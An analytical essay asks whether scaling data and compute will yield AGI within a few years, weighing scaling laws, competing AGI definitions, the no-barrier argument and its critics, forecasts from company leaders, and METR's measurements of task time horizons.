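# Will data and scale alone produce artificial general intelligence within a few years?

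## What "data and scale alone" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a careful timeline spreads probability over many years instead of naming a single year. Timelines have become much shorter since 2020, and several heads of leading AI companies now expect AGI within a few years.

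One argument for short timelines, the no-barrier argument, holds that AI systems improve when developers give them more data and computing power, and that both will keep growing for some years. On this view, none of the current systems' failings looks likely to persist through five more years of that growth, so AGI is probably about five years away. Critics reply that the data is running out, that each improvement takes more resources than the last, or that current methods lack something essential. But much of the disagreement comes from two loosely defined terms, "data and scale alone" and "AGI".

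### How developers make a language model

The systems here are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network is given a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this step across trillions of tokens. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a long review of the evidence by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the growth in the computation used in training at more than fourfold a year.

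A network fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. At first the scores came mainly from people judging which answers were most helpful. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code problems. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training reinforces the chains that led to correct answers. In 2024 this work used a tiny fraction of training compute, but by October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, it used most of it.

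Developers can also increase test-time compute, the computation a model uses after training to work out an answer. When OpenAI let its 2024 reasoning model o1 work for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising.

The remaining input is scaffolding, the software around the model that lets it act as an agent instead of only answering questions. The scaffolding supplies a goal, a memory and tools such as a web browser. The model plans, uses a tool, reads the result, revises the plan and repeats. Scaling this up means longer loops, better tools and more copies working together. Small gains in reliability compound over these loops. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing a 20-step job from about 12% to about 82%.

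### The scaling law

For pretraining there is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

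L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because human text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but with exponents this small, each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying N or D by a larger factor.

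Training compute, C, is approximately 6 × N × D. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and working out the adjustments takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count and found it within about 10% at every model size they checked.

With a fixed compute budget, training a bigger model means using less text. Earlier work had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the rule against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or just over one token per parameter. Their own model, Chinchilla, used about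 the same compute with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and about 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

The gap between those two comparisons matters because the law predicts loss, while people want ability, and the formula doesn't predict how much ability a given drop in loss will produce. The rule also calls for ten times as much text when compute increases a hundredfold, which is why the size of the world's stock of text matters to the argument.

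The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that they imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the original paper's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. They recovered 240 data points from a published chart and refitted the law, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the main cause of the error, a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The new values give a best ratio of about 20, so the rule of thumb still holds, but they are a better basis for extrapolation than the 2022 constants.

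As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the 20-to-1 ratio only minimises loss for a fixed *training* budget. A company that expects heavy use will often prefer a smaller model trained on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Three readings of "alone"

The Chinchilla law covers pretraining and nothing else. It has no term for reinforcement learning, for thinking time or for scaffolding. That is the first reason why "data and scale alone will get us to AGI" is ambiguous. It can mean any of these:

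- (a) Pretraining alone: developers take the existing recipe for pretraining and make it larger.
- (b) All four inputs: developers also enlarge reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding, using methods they already have.
- (c) Scale plus research: all of that continues, and researchers go on finding improvements at roughly the rate they have so far.

The model o1 shows how a claim about pretraining can differ from a claim about AI progress in general. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of GPT-4o, and 80,000 Hours reports that it reached 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing the year before. Someone who said in 2023 that bigger pretraining runs would never produce good scientific reasoning and someone who said that progress would continue could both feel vindicated,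 because the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives estimates that show how much research adds to scale. It breaks the growth of AI's resources into three yearly factors. Compute per dollar improves about 1.5 times, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. Together they multiply to roughly 11, which the report rounds down to 10. Over five years, the first two factors compound to about 740, and better algorithms multiply that by another 243. These estimates are rough, and the algorithmic one is among the shakier, but a forecast that leaves out new ideas describes a different and much slower process.

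Genewein and colleagues also attribute most of the algorithmic gain to the combined effect of many small changes, and only a little to rare breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design that language models use. This makes the scale-plus-research reading defensible, because steady small improvements can be extrapolated in a way that rare breakthroughs can't.

A person can therefore consistently reject pretraining alone and accept scale plus research. 80,000 Hours is close to that position. It says that the growth of pretraining has slowed because more effective methods emerged, expects at least one further "driver" of progress by 2030, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, complains in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that for 25 years he has heard promises of a solution next year "with a little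 bit more data". That is a fair criticism of pretraining alone, but a defender of scale plus research can accept it without changing position. Marcus's wider charge, that language models are flawed imitators of intelligence, also applies to scale plus research and needs a separate answer.

The scale-plus-research reading is weak because it doesn't specify how new an idea can be and still count as scaling. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was a new idea in 2024, and now developers "just scale" it. If a method for learning continually on the job appears in 2028, optimists will call it ordinary research and sceptics will call it the missing breakthrough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, draws a similarly unclear line. Its "scaling maximalists", who expect AGI between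 the late 2020s and the early 2030s, already allow for incremental improvements in algorithms. The more optimistic of its "paradigm shift advocates" want "targeted" innovations and expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Both groups expect new ideas, but they disagree about how large the ideas must be and how long they will take. A forecaster who says "scale will do it" should therefore say how large an idea they are assuming.

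### How the definition moves the date

The term "AGI" causes at least as much trouble. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. A few are enough to show how the choice of definition affects a forecast.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard theory from human intelligence testing, and each counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%, and a straight line through those scores reaches 100% before 2030. But both models score zero for storing new long-term memories, so that ability shows no progress to extrapolate. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so mathematical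 ability beyond GPT-5's does not bring a model closer to AGI under this definition.

Sarma and colleagues instead use an economic definition, applying the term AGI mainly to systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Such a system might have odd gaps in its memory and still qualify, as long as they did not stop it from doing that work.

In a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" arrives when the same is true of every occupation. The combined forecasts, which RAND also reports, gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

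That is a gap of 69 years between two things that should be nearly the same, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Both questions told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", contrary to RAND's summary, which says that full automation also requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Others may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or grown more cautious after the preceding questions about truck drivers and surgeons. Answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put even odds on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year put even odds on it within 34. The dates are now old, but the results still show that a survey median depends partly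 on the wording.

Even forecasts that share a label can define it differently. The forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also gave dates for "human-level machine intelligence", but there it meant being better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes every task that needs hands. Their median was 2030. The definition cannot explain all of the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047, because they were also different people answering at a later date. The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also answered 2030, but to the far more modest question of when AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

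If AGI is defined loosely enough, it already exists. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in early 2026 that it had arrived, using a definition that a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars would satisfy. R&D World reports that in the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang repeated the claim in September 2026 after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already objected, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that an earlier round of such announcements redefined the term.

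People can also talk past each other about timing, because a system can exist in a laboratory years before firms use it widely, and firms can use it for years before its effects show up in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### The positions

Even with the terms defined, people disagree about the answer. Those who see no barrier, most of whom mean all four inputs or scale plus research, expect AGI by the early 2030s. Others think that usable training data will run short, that each further gain will eventually cost more than anyone can pay, or that current methods lack something scaling can't supply, such as a model of the physical world or the ability to keep learning. The last group's dates run from the mid-2030s to the 2050s and beyond. Economic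 sceptics are a separate group who may accept an early date for the technology but still expect the economy to change slowly. The answer depends on whether data or a substitute for it will last, whether growing compute can outpace diminishing returns, whether the obstacles that earlier critics named were overcome or only reappeared in another form, and whether the people now giving dates have been right before.

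## The case that no barrier is left

In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out, several people working at a small AI company published a short assessment of the field. They saw a significant probability that AGI would arrive in less than five years, which meant by early 2028. Others had published similar dates before, but this group was unusually blunt in saying that they could think of no remaining obstacle that would last more than six months once someone put real effort into removing it.

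As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. In 2018, many obstacles stood on what the writers took to be the path to AGI. (An observation, though partly of their own beliefs.)
2. By early 2023, researchers had overcome many of them. (An observation.)
3. The writers knew of no remaining obstacle that would take more than six months of dedicated effort. (An observation about what they could think of, joined to a prediction about how long research takes.)
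4. AI companies will make that effort. (A prediction.)
5. Obstacles that nobody has thought of yet will fall about as fast. (A prediction, which the writers left unstated.)

Conclusion: AGI has a significant probability of arriving by early 2028.

As evidence of progress, they listed programs that play many different games, image generators, speech transcribers, and robots that learn from video or by practising in the physical world. They added that AI already beat humans at almost any task that could be benchmarked. One reader called that false even for tasks done entirely on a computer. Another thought robotics lagged well behind the rest, so the writers added better examples of robots. They also held that general AIs already existed and just weren't powerful enough, but they didn't say how powerful one must be to count as AGI, so people may still disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast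 came true.

The forecast depends heavily on the six-month figure. If each obstacle takes six months, researchers could clear ten in five years even if they had to take them one at a time. If separate teams work on them at once, the number of obstacles hardly matters, and the date depends on whichever one takes longest. A single problem that needed fifteen years would make the forecast wrong, however quickly the others were solved. The writers were in effect claiming that no such problem exists, and their evidence was that they couldn't think of one.

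### What readers answered

One reader offered to bet that ten authors sampled from the leading machine-learning conferences would together name more than ten well-defined obstacles that do not entirely overlap. Someone else answered that individual researchers are badly placed to judge, because each sees their own problem up close and few try to consider the whole route to AGI. In this view, researchers tend to underestimate how fast the field is moving. Another reader gave the example of Google, which had excellent engineers and every reason to watch its competitors, yet ChatGPT still caught it off guard.

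The defender of the argument conceded that the ten researchers would probably be right about what the bottlenecks were and wrong only about how long they would last. That shifts the dispute from whether obstacles exist to how long they take to clear, and there is some relevant history on that question.

A third reader looked at how long earlier AI projects took. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, took between one and a half and two years to reach professional standard. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was an internal project for at least three years before DeepMind published its best-known version. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 needed at least two and a half years to play at a professional level, and only under restricted rules. All three teams were large and well funded, and their problems were narrow and suited the methods of the day. The reader granted that researchers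 now have far more compute and that none of these projects had a whole company behind it. Even so, six months looks too short an estimate for overcoming an arbitrary obstacle, since these focused teams took three to six times as long on problems that suited their methods.

The same reader's median date for AGI was only eight or nine years away, and they accepted some chance of it within five. So the six-month claim can be wrong even if the conclusion is roughly right.

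Other replies were less certain. Someone who had worked in AI on and off since 1979 thought there was at least one serious obstacle and had seen no good work on it, but treated this as weak evidence because language models kept acquiring abilities that nobody had planned. Another reader saw several large obstacles and could not predict when they would be overcome. This reader reasoned that, with so much effort going into the field, somebody might overcome them next week, but that if capable researchers could do so easily, they should have done it by 2020.

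None of these people described their obstacles, because the writers had asked anyone who believed in a major obstacle to say only that they did. Readers assumed the reason was safety, since a clear description of the missing piece might help somebody build it. Supporters of the request argued that describing an obstacle is pointless if you are wrong about it and brings a dangerous technology closer if you are right. Critics replied that making a strong public claim while asking people to withhold the details of any rebuttal makes it hard for a community to reason well.

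Asking readers not to describe obstacles may have been a sensible safety measure, but it badly weakens the argument as evidence. Failing to find obstacles is only as informative as the search was thorough, and the natural way to widen this search was to ask a large technical readership what the writers had missed. Readers who complied with the request would send no descriptions whether they knew of a dozen obstacles or none, so the lack of descriptions favours neither side. Replies that say only that obstacles exist count a little against the writers, but nobody can tell whether two readers had the same obstacle in mind, whether it was a real obstacle, or whether somebody has since removed it.

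One reader proposed a partial remedy. People could say how many years they expected their obstacles to add, without naming the obstacles. The reader's own estimate was about three. The veteran of 1979 later revealed the obstacle, after someone else had written about it at length. It was agency. Language models knew a great deal but were poor at acting on it in pursuit of a goal, a claim specific enough to check.

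### Where the confidence came from

The case made in 2023 grew out of several years of earlier thinking. The best-known statement of that thinking is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that this is because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers, so they try to save effort by building their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This works for a while and then stops working, and a cruder method with much more computation overtakes it.

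His first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

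Sutton supports the no-barrier argument by giving a reason to distrust one kind of obstacle. When an expert says that a machine will never do X until somebody gives it a proper theory of X, the record Sutton describes suggests that the expert is probably wrong. But he was writing about which methods win, and he gave no date for AGI. The winning methods also depended on new ideas. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and someone had to work out how to apply each of them to Go.

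A year later, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern went much further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He was responding to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected returns to start falling off at around 100 billion parameters, and they had not. This led him to a hypothesis whose strong form is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

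Gwern argues that learning to predict text can lead to something like reasoning. He follows a model through its training and measures its error in bits per character, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers that to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, the sentences have begun to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny while the skills behind them become harder. A model that always matches "she" to a woman's name, instead of choosing the pronoun at random, lowers its error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People score about 0.7, and Gwern put the gap between models and people at a little over 0.4. He thinks that gap reflects nearly everything we would call thinking, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story or knowing that ice cream in a freezer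 does not melt, so a model would have to learn those things to close it.

He also proposed a mechanism. A network can lower its error by memorising examples or by learning a rule, and with little data memorising takes less capacity. With enough data, the list of memorised sums grows larger than a procedure for addition, and training then favours the procedure.

If this is right, nobody has to identify the obstacles to AGI or work on each one, because they disappear as the network grows. It also becomes natural to think, as Gwern wrote, that what matters is whether there is any way the approach might work, not whether a critic can find some way it might fail. That question suits an investor choosing which research to fund, since one success pays for many failures, but it is less useful to somebody estimating a date, who needs to know how likely the failures are.

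Gwern wrote that the argument had long seemed to him like a magic trick, logically tidy but unconvincing. He had thought that training might require more text than exists, or that models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. After GPT-3, he believed that scaling was leading in the right direction, but he still did not know how much more of it would be needed. He extrapolated that up to a thousand times more compute would cut GPT-3's error by roughly another 30%, but said that he did not know what new abilities that would bring and knew of nobody who did.

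By 2022, Gwern's worries had shifted to non-technical obstacles. The threats to progress he listed in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* were hostility among researchers, a weak economy and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made. He also expected that the ability to keep learning after training would "just happen" as models grew. In a note added in 2025, he maintained that research supported this but acknowledged that developers were not yet using the ability.

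An entry in a 2022 essay contest on AI forecasting gave a median estimate of about 2030 for AI capable enough to threaten humanity if people misused it or it had the wrong goals. The entrant noted that a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it cannot divide arbitrarily large numbers in a single step. Despite this limit, GPT-3 wrote usable code and coherent dialogue. The entrant concluded that much of what we call intelligence must be computationally easier than anyone had assumed, and that researchers had captured a surprising amount of it with surprisingly little effort.

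In the rest of the essay, the entrant dismissed possible obstacles one at a time. If transformers stalled, other designs could replace them, since a network without the transformer's central mechanism had already matched transformers of similar size. Data looked scarce only because nobody had tried hard to economise on it before the Chinchilla results. Hardware was plentiful. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had grown 25-fold in six years, to $3.8 billion, and the entrant was more than 90% confident that existing chips would suffice for AGI with the right software. The entrant did not expect existing transformers to get all the way to AGI and was counting on new methods, so the forecast depended on research as well as scale.

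The essay also shifts the burden of proof to people who expect AGI to take many decades. The entrant argued that they should be able to say where the hard problems are and should have been unsurprised by recent progress. Most had been surprised, and so had the entrant, whose guess moved from 2080 or later to 2050 after AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, and then to around 2030 after GPT-3 and the results of 2022. I think it is fair to ask for a track record, but people who expect AGI soon need one too. Somebody whose estimate has moved by fifty years in under a decade has learned that their old model was bad, but that is not yet a reason to trust the new one to within a few years.

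Defenders of the no-barrier view often argue that because natural selection, a slow and unintelligent process, produced general intelligence, there can only be so many truly hard problems to solve. This is the closest the no-barrier view comes to supporting its unstated premise about obstacles nobody has thought of. The argument does limit how hard the whole task can be, but only loosely, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

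### A request for better arguments

By December 2024, forecasts of AGI within five years had become common in online discussions of AI safety, and one participant asked for the strongest case behind them. Much of what this person had read seemed to amount to a feeling, based on recent progress, that AGI was near. Researchers elsewhere generally did not share that feeling. In a poll of 138 people at a 2024 workshop on AGI, 16.6% expected it within five years and 37% thought it would take more than twenty.

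The most useful answer proposed was to estimate when AI will reach top scores on the hardest benchmarks available, list the gaps between doing well on them and doing the real work, and then estimate how quickly developers are crossing each gap. The person who offered it was unsure of the details but liked that it would improve as data came in. It is in effect the 2023 argument with the missing list of obstacles added.

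In another answer, the writer named gaps but argued that they were small. Language models of the time could not carry out long tasks or direct their own learning. But the writer argued that simple scaffolding can turn a model into an agent, and that a memory for past events would let it learn from its attempts. On this account, people manage long tasks by checking their work and fixing their mistakes, rather than by being almost perfectly reliable, and an AI could do the same. Because each ability would strengthen the others, the writer expected an AI that acts and learns by itself within five years.

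A third answer was that the next few years would be special because spending on training was rising at a rate that could last only until about 2028 or 2029. After that, unless AI had become enormously profitable, nobody would pay for the next increase, and progress would slow to the pace of chip improvement. The chance of AGI in any given year is therefore highest while spending is still rising. This reason for the five-year window does not depend on anyone's failure to imagine obstacles. It also implies that if AGI has not arrived by 2030, forecasters should expect a longer wait, although this writer still thought it unlikely to take until 2040.

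In the boldest reply, the writer described a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. AI ability doubles every two years with human effort alone, then in one year once AI does half the work, then in six months, then in three. The intervals from one year onwards add up to only two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the writer put superintelligence between January and August 2026, but gave the scenario only a 20% chance. August 2026 passed without superintelligence. The sum is correct, but the intervals shrink this way only if each doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research, and the writer admitted having no support for that.

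Another argument was that nobody has a good model of what AGI requires, so forecasts should give some probability to a wide range of dates, including the next few years. That seems right to me, and it is a good reason to prepare for early AGI. But it cannot show that early AGI is likely, because the same ignorance means we should also give some probability to the 2040s and beyond.

Two of the people who answered said they were keeping part of their reasoning private because they feared helping developers. Nearly two years after the original request, the strongest case was still not fully public.

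### Company leaders in 2026

The heads of AI companies now make versions of the argument. In April 2026 the journalist Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked Brockman about the company's decision to concentrate on its GPT models. Brockman said that the debate over how far text models could go was over, that they would go to AGI, and that OpenAI had "line of sight" to it. He put current systems at "70-80% there" and expected AGI "within the next couple of years", so by about spring 2028. He also said that almost any mathematically sound idea now gives fairly good results, which is close to the 2023 claim.

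By AGI he meant a system that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. He conceded that where to draw the line was, for now, more of a "vibe" than science, which makes the 70–80% hard to interpret. He also described an apparent obstacle, which he expected to be temporary. OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks with checkable answers, but had been less able to teach them things like poetry, where attempts are hard to grade.

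Brockman has a large stake in the answer because he runs OpenAI's data-centre construction. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to it while taking in about $13 billion a year. Commitments more than a hundred times annual revenue make sense only if the technology keeps improving a great deal. His stake doesn't show that he is wrong, and he sees models months before the public does, but outsiders cannot tell how far his company's needs shape his view.

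Some of Brockman's peers disagree with him about the route. The Decoder, reporting the same interview, noted that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, both argue that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. Hassabis has as much commercial reason as Brockman to be optimistic about AI, so his doubt about this route deserves some weight.

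Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out. He saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive between January 2027 and January 2028, and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive in the next few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made him sound more certain, describing his "strong belief" that the world would face the reality of powerful AI "within a year or two". His definition of powerful AI is also more demanding than most. The AI must be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

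Amodei also has a company to finance and models to sell, though he used the essay to argue that the technology is dangerous and needs some regulation. He calls part of his case an intuition and writes that he can sense the pace of progress from inside Anthropic. Another part is feedback, since Claude, Anthropic's model, already writes much of the code for its successors, and he thought a generation of AI might build the next one by itself within one to two years. His main argument is an extrapolation. He says that AI's measured abilities have risen smoothly for a decade and that if the exponential continues, AI must overtake people at essentially everything within a few years. He grants that it may not continue. Other people can check this argument against measurements, unlike a claim that nobody can think of an obstacle.

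## The case from measured trends

In a March 2025 review for 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, Benjamin Todd made a checkable argument from measured trends. He identifies what has been driving progress, estimates how long those drivers can last, and extrapolates measurements of AI ability over that period.

Developers already know how to enlarge the four inputs that drive progress. In pretraining, "effective compute", which counts both extra compute and better algorithms, grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, by around 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That is about the same increase as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2, released in 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. The 2028 model would cost roughly $10 billion to train, and the leading AI companies already have combined revenue of about $100 billion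 a year.

Reinforcement learning had even more room to grow in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just used only about $1 million of compute on it to build a strong reasoning model. Reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so much of that room is gone, and from here its share of compute can grow only as fast as the total. Useful thinking time rose from about a minute for GPT-4o to about an hour for o1. Todd estimates that the AI agents that solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026 did the equivalent of a thousand years of human thinking. As for scaffolding, many software engineers began to find agents reliable enough in early 2026, and each job an agent completes can become training data for its successor.

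Todd expects all four drivers to continue until at least 2028. Soon afterwards, limits on chips, power and money will probably slow the growth of compute, and AI companies cannot keep doubling their research staff every one to three years.

### A window as well as a date

Todd concludes from these limits that AI will probably either reach AGI by about 2030 or start to improve much more slowly, as one answer to the December 2024 request also concluded. To see how this affects a forecast, suppose nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that suffices. At twelvefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes slightly less than a year. If compute and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold annually, and a tenfold increase would take almost three years. The chance of AGI arriving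 in any one year would then fall by about two-thirds, so a forecaster whose date passes without AGI can't simply postpone it by a few years.

Todd assigns very roughly a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to it having them later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades in which the world looks fairly normal. Todd adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

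But progress could slow before AI reaches AGI, so the existence of a window doesn't show that AGI will arrive within it. To argue that it will, Todd extrapolates two measurements. One is the revenue of the leading AI companies, whose growth has accelerated from threefold in 2024 to 5.5-fold so far in 2026. Even at threefold growth, revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030, and Todd guesses that AI earning that much could do most remote work. Todd says the $10 trillion figure is right only to an order of magnitude. The other is the time horizon, which has become the most widely used number in the debate.

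### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the time a model spends working.

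Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then convert it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. A program can score every task.

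Skilled professionals with about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

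Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. For 80% success, β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of e^(1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

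If a curve with that slope still fit at 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could then manage only five-minute tasks at 99% reliability. METR does not publish 99% figures because measuring them would take many more tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Many jobs need that kind of reliability, which helps explain why long horizons have not yet led to much automation.

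GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled every 207 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, on which the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. By May, those tasks were also too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

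In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. A month of work (167 hours) is about two doublings from 40 hours, so the 50% horizon would reach it around the middle of 2027, or by early 2028 if doubling slowed to the old seven months. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their own trend in 2025 and expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

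The fast pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the rest. The essay was right about the share of compute, but the November figures show no slowdown so far. A trend fitted over two years or more would take time to show one.

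### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which supports extrapolating the trend, at least within the range of messiness in METR's suite.

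The human times also come from people who had never seen the project. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio holds for longer tasks, a "working week" on METR's scale is about two to eight hours of work for someone who knows the project.

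OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

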